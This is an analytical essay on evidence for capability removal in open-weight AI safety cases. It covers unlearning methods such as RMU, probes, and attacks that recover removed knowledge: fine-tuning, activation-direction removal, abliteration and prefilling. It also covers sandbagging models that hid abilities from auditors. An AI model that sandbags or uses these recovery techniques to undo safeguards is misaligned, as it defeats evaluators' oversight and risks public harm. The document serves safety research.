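# What evidence of capability removal a safety case for open-weight AI release should require

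## What a safety case has to show once the weights are public

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers it learned in training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these models from fully open-source ones, since most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code. The weights are enough to run the model on private machines, edit it and train it further. Researchers can inspect the internals of a near-frontier system, hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and speakers of languages with few speakers can adapt a model for themselves when no large company would do it for them.

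Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer filter requests, watch for abuse or withdraw the model if problems emerge, as it could if it only served the model over the internet. Some developers therefore try to remove dangerous capabilities before release, either by filtering the training data or by unlearning, which is further training meant to make a finished model lose chosen knowledge or skills. Anyone asked to rely on the result needs to know what evidence would show that the capability is gone.

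### Safety cases and the inability argument

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation demonstrate safety in a document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. It has an objective, arguments that the developer has met the objective, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the case does not hold. The paper's sample objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the arguments convince them. The developer therefore has to explain why passing its tests makes the bad outcome unlikely, not just list the tests.

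Open weights first make it difficult to define the safety case's scope. The developer of a hosted model can include its filters and account checks in the scope, but once the weights are public, the scope covers whatever anyone does with the file. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that traditional safety cases depend on a design that doesn't change after engineers have validated it, whereas fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) changes an AI model's risks after validation.

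*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the available arguments into four families. An inability argument is that the system cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting. A control argument is that restrictions around the system prevent harm it could otherwise cause, which presupposes that the weights are secure. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would not misbehave even though it could, but this gives little assurance when a stranger can retrain it. A deference argument relies on the judgment of a credible AI adviser, and that judgment would still need a basis. A safety case for a publicly downloadable model therefore has to rely mainly on inability.

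The standard inability argument has six premises:

1. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, has identified the strategies by which users or the AI system could cause the harm if nothing restricted the system, as after an open release.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, harmless stand-ins chosen so that a system which fails them could not carry out the strategies either.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it to do them, for example on human demonstrations.
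4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability at the proxy tasks the system has.
5. The system will stay incapable as it learns, or as people modify it, during the period of deployment.
6. The red team is about as good as real users and AI systems at finding harmful strategies.

Safety cases need to show failure after fine-tuning because a capability is easier to prove than its absence. A developer can prove that a model has a capability by demonstrating it once, but a failed demonstration may only mean that the prompt was clumsy or the model held back on purpose. Training the model on worked examples of the task rules out many such explanations. Clymer and colleagues call this method, supervised fine-tuning, the gold standard, and treat a failed attempt with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own good attempts, as weaker evidence. They also list ways in which supervised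 fine-tuning can miss a capability. The demonstrations may show a different route to the goal from the one the model could have used, the optimisation may fail, the data may be too scarce or too uniform, or a sufficiently advanced system might resist the training. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how well the fine-tuning was done. They ask whether a system can be "quickly" fine-tuned to do the tasks, but that word doesn't specify how much fine-tuning to test, which is most of the dispute over open weights.

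Publishing the weights weakens the premise that the system stays incapable more than it weakens any other premise. Clymer and colleagues note that someone could train an open-sourced model on data that elicits new capabilities. They offer two remedies. The developer can keep monitoring capabilities after deployment, which they note requires secure weights, or forecast how far the model could improve and show that it would still be comfortably below the dangerous level. For a model served online, Buhl and colleagues sketch a margin that covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, plus further training with over 10% of the original training compute. If the actual gains exceed that margin, the developer writes a new safety case, which works only if the developer can act on it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which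 works out an inability argument for cyberattacks, also relies on monitoring and a revision protocol to deal with novel attacks. It notes that a case for an open system needs more foresight because nobody can take the system offline.

Once the weights are public, the two premises merge. The developer has to rule out modification through fine-tuning by other people, on data the developer never sees. The developer's own fine-tuning test is a forecast of what those people will achieve.

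A large margin of safety is easier to show for a weak model. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They want a large margin in general because it is hard to rule out that modifications after release will make an AI system dangerous. Developers of strong open models cannot argue that their models are too weak to be dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests before the August 2025 release of gpt-oss-120b, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. The best models on that test, open and closed, scored within five points of the estimate for human experts. A developer of a model this capable can argue inability only by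 arguing that it removed the capability.

### What publication changes, and for whom

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filters on a model's inputs and outputs are separate programs, so a user who runs the model privately can leave them out. Safeguards inside the weights are a little harder to remove. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, current protective fine-tuning can be undone in minutes with dozens of training examples. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

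Nobody monitors how a downloaded model is used, so the developer cannot detect abuse, trace it or learn from it. The developer also cannot undo a release. It can stop offering the file and publish a better one, but the old copies will still work. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, for which Casper and colleagues report over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

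A safety case has to address an attacker who holds a complete copy of the model and can work on it unobserved for as long as they like. They can train all or some of the weights on any data they have. They can also prune the network, merge it with another model, store it at lower precision, or push its internal activations in a chosen direction. They can put a textbook chapter in the prompt and ask the model to reason from it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied in this way. The attacker can try a hundred approaches and keep the one that works. It is prudent to assume that they know how the developer removed the capability, since safety researchers publish their methods and anyone can examine the weights.

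It is harder to decide how much money and skill to assume this attacker has. Fine-tuning is cheap by the standards of AI development. The heaviest attack in *Deep Ignorance* trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 300 million tokens of biology text. This took roughly 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which an individual can rent. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, but leave open whether finding suitable training data would delay an attacker. Frontier models are much larger than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from frontier models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning them takes serious hardware and expertise.

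That argument is less reassuring than it seems because, as the same framework notes, a single modified version can spread to many users. Only one person or group needs the skill to restore a capability. The hardware needed to run the modified model remains a barrier for each user, at least until someone compresses the model.

A test that allows the attacker unlimited resources cannot show that a capability has been removed, because enough fine-tuning on enough data will teach any model anything. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which studies releases where the provider keeps part of the model protected, limits attackers to materially fewer resources than the original training took, on the grounds that an attacker with more could train a separate harmful model instead. The same reasoning applies to fully open weights and sets an upper limit on the attacks a model should have to withstand. If restoring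 the capability takes as many resources as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it, the released model gives the attacker no head start. The developer still has to choose an attack budget, the largest effort its test allows, and "materially fewer resources" than a frontier training run can be a great deal of money.

### Three meanings of "removed"

Developers and researchers mean different things when they say a capability is gone. They may mean that it no longer shows in the model's behaviour, because the model answers dangerous questions wrongly or not at all. They may mean that the information is no longer there, so nobody could recover it by examining the model's internals. Or they may mean that the capability has become hard to restore, which is the meaning that matters for the attacker just described.

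A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its knowledge stays. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and co-authors that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities, which creates the illusion that they have changed, and that a little further training revives them. In this condition, called suppression, the model no longer shows the capability, but someone can easily restore it from what the weights still hold. An open release needs removal, which means that restoring the capability takes about as much effort as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it.

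*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that erasing the information does not guarantee that recovery will be difficult. It also provides the definitions needed to state this exactly.

Let θ stand for the released weights and L(θ) for the model's average loss on the attacker's dataset, which is a measure of how wrong its answers are. An attack A specifies which weights to train, the optimiser, the rule for step sizes and how the attacker samples the data. Write θₜ for the weights after t training steps. The recovery time under that attack is

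τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

where ε is the loss at which the evaluator counts the capability as restored, and E averages over the attack's random choices. If the loss never falls that far, the recovery time is infinite. An attacker picks the attack, however, so the quantity that matters is the minimum over a whole family F of attacks:

τ(θ; F) = the minimum of τ(θ; A) over all attacks A in F

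A model with one learnable parameter, a, gives a simple example. Its input X is +1 or −1, the right answer Y equals X, and its output is aX. If the developer releases it with a = 0, the output is always 0 and carries no information about the right answer, so no decoder of the output could do better than guessing. But the loss is ½(a − 1)², which has slope −1 at a = 0, so one gradient step of size 1 takes a to 1 and the loss to zero. Recovery is this fast because the input already contains everything the task needs.

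A slight change to the example shows why the definition needs the minimum. Let the output be abX, where a and b are learnable. The releases (a = 0, b = 1) and (a = 0, b = 0) both output 0 and carry no information. One step of gradient descent restores the task from the first release. Gradient descent never moves from the second because both slopes are zero, so an evaluator who tried only gradient descent would record an infinite recovery time. But an attacker who set b to 1 by hand before training would restore the task in one step.

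A harmful example can also have almost no effect on a model's behaviour while the model still retains the information in it. Rosati and colleagues consider a model that sees one harmful example followed by harmless ones, each of which shrinks the trace of the harmful one by the same factor. With a step size of 0.1 and fifty harmless examples, the trace falls from 0.1 to about 0.0005, compared with +1 or −1 for the harmful answer. The sign of the trace still gives the harmful label exactly, so in the strict sense no information has been lost.

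These examples are toys, but the need to search over attacks also arises in real networks. Rosati and colleagues scrubbed a skill from BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, and then retrained it. In one run, recovery took 280 steps. When they repeated that run after multiplying one set of attention weights by 32 and dividing its partner set by 32, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged, recovery took 25 steps. A comparable model that had never learned the skill needed about 75. The scrubbed model therefore took longer to learn the skill than the never-trained one under the first attack but less time under the second, which on the definition above would make the intervention suppression. The comparison is imperfect because it rests on a single run and the never-trained model did not get the same rescaling. Still, it shows how much a verdict of "removed" can depend on whether the evaluation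 includes an attack that takes one pass over the weights.

Each attack that an evaluator tries gives an upper bound on the true recovery time. A safety case needs a lower bound, which means a reason to think that no attack within the budget recovers the capability faster. The gap between the two bounds exists in every test of removal on weights that strangers can train, and a developer can narrow it only by trying a wide range of attacks and using skilled attackers. The number of training steps is also only a partial measure of what recovery requires. A full measure would include tokens, computing time, data and skill, and the step count leaves out the resources used by a preparatory trick like the rescaling above.

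### WMDP, the usual stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Testing for capability removal requires a target task, but evaluators can hardly publish instructions for a weapon to test whether models know them. Most of the research uses WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark that Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024. Subject experts wrote its biology part, WMDP-Bio, as four-option questions on knowledge that is adjacent to biological weapons but harmless in itself. One example is which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. O'Brien and colleagues state that the benchmark tests factual knowledge related to biological risk and does not measure the ability to cause harm, which may also require skills such as interpreting images or operating tools.

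A model can also beat chance on the public benchmark without knowing any biology. Random guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They trained their own models only until these reached 50%, four points higher. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest answer is correct in 42% of questions and that options such as "All of the above" are right most of the time. Its test model, Google's small gemma-2b-it, answered 172 questions correctly in every possible order of the options. With the question deleted, it still answered 39 of those correctly in every order.

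If a model's score rises after a fine-tuning attack, it is hard to tell whether removal failed. The attack may have restored knowledge of virology, or it may have taught the model how multiple-choice tests work. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports a hint of the second effect on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Among 21 questions on which an attack raised accuracy, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other 7. The sample is tiny, but it is reasonable to suspect that some of the gain came from learning the test format.

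O'Brien and colleagues repaired WMDP-Bio in two ways. They dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second set of 1,076 questions in which the model sees each answer separately and the evaluator compares how probable the model finds them. Reviewers should be somewhat sceptical of a safety case that cites scores from the unrepaired benchmark. Even the repaired versions can show only that the model fails the proxy tasks, so the developer still has to argue that a model without these facts could not help with the real task.

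### Four candidate tests

With a target task in hand, a developer can offer four kinds of evidence that a capability has gone:

- Probe failure: a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations can no longer read the dangerous knowledge from them.
- Failed red-team elicitation: skilled testers, using prompts and other means short of training the weights, cannot get the model to show the capability.
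- Resistance to relearning: when someone fine-tunes the model on data that does not contain the tested facts, those facts do not come back.
- Tamper resistance: bringing the capability up to a set level takes a large amount of fine-tuning, on whatever data the attacker has.

Some developers train their own model to be as dangerous as they can make it and measure how dangerous it becomes, instead of assessing whether capabilities have been removed.

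## Probe failure: the knowledge can no longer be read from the activations

A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers called activations. Each layer of the network updates the list, and the output layer converts the final version into a score for every possible next word. A developer who reports that probes fail claims that the dangerous knowledge has disappeared from the activations, not only from the model's answers.

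Activations are worth probing because a model's output can carry no trace of something they contain, as *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves. The function that turns scores into probabilities depends only on the differences between scores. If shifting the activations in some direction raises every score by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same, so the shift is visible in the activations but not in the output. Unlearning could therefore pass every test of behaviour by making the output layer insensitive to the knowledge while leaving it in the activations.

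The proof shows only that this can happen, but they also found cases of it. They took a model that had unlearned a set of news articles through negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to make unwanted answers less likely. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party, the model answered 2004, but a decoder they had trained on the activations at layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005.

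### How to train a probe

A probe is a classifier that predicts the answer to a question from the model's activations. To train one, researchers run the model on questions whose answers they know and save the activations at one layer and one position in the text. They fit the probe on some of the questions and measure its accuracy on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum.

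*LUMOS* (2026) uses a typical current method for probing. It pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, saves the activations at the last token (word piece) of each answer, and trains a probe at every layer to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It then uses a separate set of questions to choose which layer's probe to keep.

Testing on new questions matters because a probe trained on half of a set of virology questions has had no chance to learn the facts in the other half. If it picks the right answers there, the activations must mark them in a way that carries over between questions. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) uses linear probes because a simple probe is less likely to learn the task on its own, although it notes that simplicity doesn't guarantee this.

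A probe can also score no better than chance for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge. The researchers may have picked the wrong layer or trained on too few examples, or the activations may hold the answer in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out. Running the same probe on the model before unlearning can rule out some of these explanations. If the probe fails there too, its failure after unlearning is not evidence that the knowledge was removed.

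### RMU and the probing result of 2024

The paper that introduced the WMDP benchmark also introduced an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), and used probe failure as evidence that the method worked. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe RMU as follows:

1. Collect text to forget and text to keep. For biology, the text to forget was a set of research papers behind the benchmark's questions. The text to keep came from Wikipedia, because biology text might have taught the model the same knowledge again.
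2. Choose a layer and draw a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed throughout training.
3. On the text to forget, push the activations at that layer towards c·u, where c is a chosen scale. The loss is the average over tokens of ‖h_new − c·u‖², where h_new is the activation of the model in training.
4. On the text to keep, hold the activations where they were. The loss is the average of ‖h_new − h_old‖², where h_old is the activation of the original model.
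5. Minimise the first loss plus α times the second, where α sets the balance, and change only the weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing scores 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, though accuracy on its virology section fell sharply. On the larger Yi-34B, biology accuracy fell from 75.3% to 30.7%.

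Li and colleagues recognised that a model might retain knowledge that its answers don't reveal, so they trained linear probes at every layer to choose among the four answers. They trained the probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and they concluded that RMU does more than superficially mask the information. A year later, *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested eight unlearning methods with prompts, output scores and probes, and also judged RMU robust.

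The 2024 probes were trained on little data. The biology benchmark has 1,273 questions, which leaves about 636 for training, while each activation in Zephyr-7B consists of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe with that many weights can fit 636 examples perfectly without learning anything that carries over to new questions.

Step 5 of the method has a more serious problem. RMU changes the weights of three layers, which are early in the network in Zephyr-7B. It leaves the later layers unchanged, including whatever knowledge they store. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, reports that on a hazardous question the retrained layers add a large, meaningless vector to the activations, and the later layers produce gibberish from it. The researchers estimated the direction of that vector by comparing the average activations of the original and unlearned models, then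 removed that direction from the activations as the model ran, without any training. This recovered about 71% of the accuracy that RMU had removed on biology and 45% on cybersecurity. On the scores in the WMDP paper, the biology recovery would raise Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 31% to about 54%.

A probe reads only what the model has computed for a particular input, not what its weights would compute under other conditions. With the junk vector present, the later layers did not compute the answer, so the probe could not find it in the activations. When the researchers removed the vector, the same weights produced much of the knowledge. Their failure to recover the rest may reflect real damage to the three retrained layers, but their attempts to confirm this were inconclusive.

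Their method needs the original model, which an attacker would not have if the developer released only the unlearned version. This is probably a weak obstacle, since an attacker should be able to find a large vector that appears only on hazardous questions by comparing activations on hazardous and harmless questions. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested the same idea on several unlearning methods. Removing one direction raised biology scores substantially for RMU and recovered 64% of the lost accuracy for NPO, while removing random directions had no significant effect. The paper did not confirm any recovery for two of the other methods.

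The WMDP paper proposed RMU for closed models, where a company would let customers fine-tune a model through its service, then apply unlearning to the result before serving it. One WMDP author made this point in reply to the research note, and another commenter from the team added that the paper acknowledges weakness against attackers who hold the weights. Someone who uses RMU's probing result to defend an open release is therefore relying on the method for a purpose it was not designed for. RMU passed the probe test but fails the stronger test of fine-tuning, which brings the knowledge back, as Deeb and Roger (2024) discuss in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*.

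### One failed probe, every failed probe, no information

"The probe fails" can mean that one classifier failed, that every classifier of some type would fail, or that no conceivable classifier could succeed. People who claim that a capability has been removed tend to treat evidence for the first and weakest of these meanings as evidence for the last and strongest.

A linear probe can fail even when the activations fully determine the answer. Suppose that two activations, h₁ and h₂, are each independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, and that the right answer is "yes" when they have the same sign. Each activation is then positive half the time in both the "yes" and the "no" cases, so the best fit for a logistic linear probe is to output 50% for everything. But a probe that multiplies the two activations together is right every time.

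Mutual information makes the strongest claim precise. Let Y be the right answer and Z the activations. Then

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − the lowest average log loss that any decoder of Z can achieve

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the activations. For two equally likely answers, H(Y) is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, the unit of information when the logarithm is natural. If I(Y; Z) is zero, the activations and the answer are statistically independent, and no decoder of any type does better than one that ignores the activations.

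Because the formula takes a minimum over probes, a successful probe is stronger evidence than a failed one. No probe's loss can be below that minimum, so H(Y) minus a probe's loss is a lower bound on the information present. A successful probe therefore proves that at least that much information is there, while a failed probe gives a lower bound of about zero, which holds however much information is present.

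Reisizadeh and colleagues showed how much the choice of probe matters for RMU. They rewrote the WMDP biology questions as open questions and trained a decoder at each layer to generate the answer in words. Each decoder starts as a copy of the model's output layer, which is a linear map. They trained the decoders on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice score of the methods they compared (31.2%, against 41.6% and 42.5% for two others), yet leaked substantially more through this kind of decoder. They argue that a model can fail multiple-choice questions if unlearning merely disturbs how it ranks the four answer letters at one position.

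Zero mutual information between the activations and the answer is the wrong requirement for factual knowledge, because the measure covers every decoder, including one that already knows virology. If the activations still record which question the user asked, that decoder can work out the answer from the question alone. A model that never saw any virology but represents the question accurately would therefore have high mutual information with the answer and fail the test, even though it is the ideal outcome of removal. A model passes only if it garbles the question itself, which is roughly what RMU does.

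### No information, and one step from recovery

Zero mutual information does not make a capability hard to restore either. In the one-parameter example from Rosati and colleagues described earlier, the developer releases the model at a = 0, so the output aX carries no information about the right answer. Yet one gradient step of size 1 restores the capability completely.

It is instructive to compare this release with one at a = 0.001. The output is then +0.001 or −0.001, and its sign gives the right answer every time. The information goes from nothing to the maximum, while the cost of recovery hardly changes:

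| Release | Output | Information about the answer | Loss at release | Loss after one step of size 1 | Steps of size 0.1 that cut the loss by 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | always 0 | 0 nats | 0.5 | 0 | 22 |
| a = 0.001 | +0.001 or −0.001 | 0.693 nats | 0.499 | 0 | 22 |

The model in the first row would pass a test with a perfect probe and the model in the second would fail it, although an attacker would have no reason to prefer either model.

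Rosati and colleagues show that the same thing happens in any linear layer. If a layer computes Wφ(x) + b from features φ(x), a small change to W alters the output in proportion to φ(x), whatever W is. Setting W to zero deletes all the information from the layer's output but leaves its response to training intact. They tested this on Pythia-160M, a small language model, by adding three trained layers in sequence to sort news articles into four topics. They set the middle layer to zero, so that its output was the same for every article. Retraining only that layer brought accuracy above 70% (chance is 25%) in a median of one step.

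A probe placed one layer lower would have found the topics immediately, which is a good reason to probe every layer. Their experiment on the small model BERT-Tiny partly answers the objection that this would fool only a careless evaluator, since there they scrubbed the representations at all three points they measured. They trained the model on news topics and then pushed its activations for World and Business stories towards those of randomly chosen stories on other topics. Accuracy on the two scrubbed topics fell from 91.7% to 53.4%, where chance is 50%. Fresh linear probes on the last layer found 0.115 nats of information, down from 0.457.

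The rescaling described earlier, which cut recovery from 280 steps to 25, leaves the activations passed between layers unchanged. Any probe of those activations, however powerful, must give the same result for both versions of the model, so probing cannot show which one is faster to restore. The elevenfold speed-up may not be typical, since it comes from a single run with plain gradient descent and the paper notes that other optimisers need their own analysis, but the probe results would be identical whatever its size.

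### When a probe succeeds without dangerous knowledge

A control in the BERT experiment shows that a successful probe does not prove that removal failed. Rosati and colleagues ran the same probes on a BERT-Tiny with random weights, which had never learned anything, and measured 0.140 nats, more than in the scrubbed model. But the random model needed more than 1,000 steps to learn the task, while the scrubbed model recovered in 252 on average, so ranking the two by probe would put them in the wrong order.

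This is probably because World and Business stories use different words, and even a random network preserves some of that difference. Questions about dangerous subjects have similar shortcuts. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the public version of WMDP's biology questions, so a probe that detects answer length could score well above chance without detecting any knowledge of virology.

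The generative decoders of Reisizadeh and colleagues may also get some answers right because of what they learned in their own training. On TOFU, one of the benchmarks used, the model has to forget the answers to 400 questions about 20 invented authors. The decoder is trained on 80% of the questions, and those 320 answers may help it guess the other 80. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, warn more generally that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model they are testing. Training the same decoder on a model that never saw the invented biographies would show how much the decoder had learned from its own training.

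A stricter design excludes the deleted material from the probe's training data. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses sequences generated by artificial rules, and fine-tuning deletes some of these rules from the model. It trains the probe only on sequences that follow the surviving rules, then tests it on sequences containing a deleted one. The probe can succeed only if the model still represents the deleted rule in the same way as the others. Success is therefore much stronger evidence that the rule survives, but failure is weaker evidence that it is gone, because the model may have kept it in a different form.

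*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) takes similar care when intervening on the activations. It made a model unlearn a set of shuffled authors, used the result to estimate how unlearning changes activations in general, and added a vector to the tested model to correct for that change. The vector contained none of the facts at issue, yet it restored over half of the lost performance on the English questions, which is hard to explain as new learning.

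### Training against the probe

Developers who know that evaluators will use probes can train a model to defeat those probes. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose doing this openly, as a better form of unlearning. Their method, PARS, trains decoders to extract the unwanted text from several layers, changes the model so that the best decoders do worse, and repeats both steps.

Their relearning results give mixed evidence on whether a model that is harder to probe is also harder to restore. On TOFU, they measure how often the model's answer implies the true one. The original model scored 26.7, PARS reduced this to 13.0, and NPO reduced it to 18.6. After an attack that fine-tuned the models on a small part of the forgotten data, both scored 20.4, so PARS lost its whole advantage over NPO.

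It did better on news articles. After the attack, its score for reproducing the articles word for word was 26.8, compared with 41.3 for SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. That is about 35% lower, although the paper claims a 61% reduction. Making knowledge harder to decode may therefore add some resistance, but a developer would have to measure that resistance by attacking the model.

Probe failure is also weaker evidence of removal when the developer has used the probes in training, because training may have made those particular probes fail without removing the knowledge. An outside evaluator would need different probes, preferably with both a different type of decoder and different questions.

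Some methods change the activations and leave the weights alone. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) rotate a model's activations while it runs whenever a query resembles the forgotten material. On a small Llama model, the answers passed TOFU's statistical test for matching a model that never saw the material (p = 0.77, where anything above 0.05 passes). They state that the content remains in the parameters, and they intend the method for models whose weights stay private. A probe placed after the rotation would mostly measure the rotation, and anyone who downloaded the model could skip the rotation.

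### Using probes in a safety case

Probes are most useful for showing quickly that removal has failed. Saving activations takes one pass through the model per question, and fitting a linear classifier to them takes little computing. If a probe recovers far more from the unlearned model than from a comparable one that never saw the dangerous material, the developer has strong evidence that knowledge survived and can resume removal work before running a more demanding fine-tuning attack. Such failures should be common. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature through mid-2026 and found no family of methods that produces the equivalent of a model retrained without the unwanted data.

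To let a reviewer interpret a failed probe, the developer should report the layers and types of decoder tried, the number of training questions, whether any probe was used in the unlearning, and what the same probes found in the original model and in the never-trained one. Even a complete report can support only the claim that those decoders didn't find the knowledge in the activations. It doesn't set a lower bound on the number of training steps an attacker needs, so it isn't enough to support the inability argument for an open release.

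## Red-team elicitation: skilled testers cannot bring the capability out

A developer can ask a red team to make the model do the dangerous task by any means short of training its weights. The testers can reword their requests, put worked examples in the prompt, give the model tools, or write the first words of its answer (prefilling). If they have the weights, they can also change the activations while the model runs, or edit the weights to remove the model's tendency to refuse. This edit, called abliteration, counts here because it requires a calculation but no training. The model passes if even the best attempt fails.

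*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. By the same rule, if a red team gives a textbook chapter to a model trained on filtered data and gets a good answer, the result is evidence about the risk of release, but it doesn't show that the filtering failed.

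Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that the definition excludes capabilities that fine-tuning could easily elicit. Even a perfect red team using it would therefore miss some of what anyone who downloads the weights could do with them.

### Why failure gives only a lower bound

As with probes, one success proves that the capability is there (if the task is too hard to guess), but failure proves much less. Write s(a) for how well the model does the task under attempt a. Then

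the best score the testers found = the maximum of s(a) over the attempts they made ≤ the maximum of s(a) over all possible attempts

The score that red-teamers elicit from a model is a lower bound on its capability, and the test doesn't measure how far that score falls below the true value. Testers with more skill, time or access can get a higher score.

Techniques that do poorly alone can also succeed in combination. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers tested a model that had learned to conceal a secret word. Asking for the word in another language failed, and prefilling worked much less well than on the other models they tested. Doing both at once was highly successful, apparently because the concealment training had not suppressed the word's translations. A red team that tried each technique only separately would have reported that the secret was safe.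 Ten techniques can be used alone or together in 1,023 ways, even without varying the wording.

### Testing through an API and testing with the weights

Someone testing a hosted model through an API can do little more than send it text. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) points out that only people who hold the weights can modify them or change the model's activations. Because of these limits and the host's filters, an API test can miss a capability that someone with the weights could elicit.

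Dombrowski and colleagues found that developers of open models typically tested only the safety-trained version they were about to publish. Alibaba reported that Qwen-2.5 rarely complied with requests about crime, fraud and similar subjects. Meta said it had evaluated Llama for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats but didn't publish its methods or results. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its R1 model. OpenAI was an exception because it tested gpt-oss with hostile fine-tuning the same year.

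The toolkit estimates how much such tests miss. It multiplies a model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio by the share of dangerous biology requests it complies with, and compares the scores before and after the safeguards are removed. For example, a hypothetical model with 70% accuracy that complies with 5% of requests scores 0.035. If removing refusal raises compliance to 95% while accuracy stays at 70%, the score rises to 0.665. Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that the gap between the two scores widened with model size.

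A reviewer judging a claim of removal should look at compliance and accuracy separately. If the capability is gone, deleting refusal should raise compliance and leave accuracy near chance. Their product can mislead, since a model that knows no biology but complies with everything would still score 0.25 by guessing.

### Planting a capability and looking for it

Researchers usually can't tell whether a failed red team missed something, because nobody knows what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by planting hidden capabilities. They trained a strong model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For example, a 7-billion-parameter coding model gave answers as poor as a 1-billion-parameter model's unless the prompt contained the password. Elicitation works if it restores the strong performance without the password.

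Fine-tuning usually recovered the hidden capability. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Worked examples in the prompt were less reliable. Every multiple-choice prompt included a correct worked example, but the locked model still underperformed because its training had included such prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their models are poorly suited to judging jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) because they made no special effort to make the models resist them.

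In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had skilled testers look for sandbagging, which means underperforming on a test while keeping the ability. One team built five models, two of which hid abilities behind a password. Another team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find those two by reading transcripts, writing prompts and using probes, but without training the models. They classified one of the five correctly.

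The testers' worst mistake was about Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one. They tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses. Cedar improved less than some of the honest models, and the testers wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Once the rules allowed training, fine-tuning Cedar on one correct demonstration raised its performance above the level its password unlocked.

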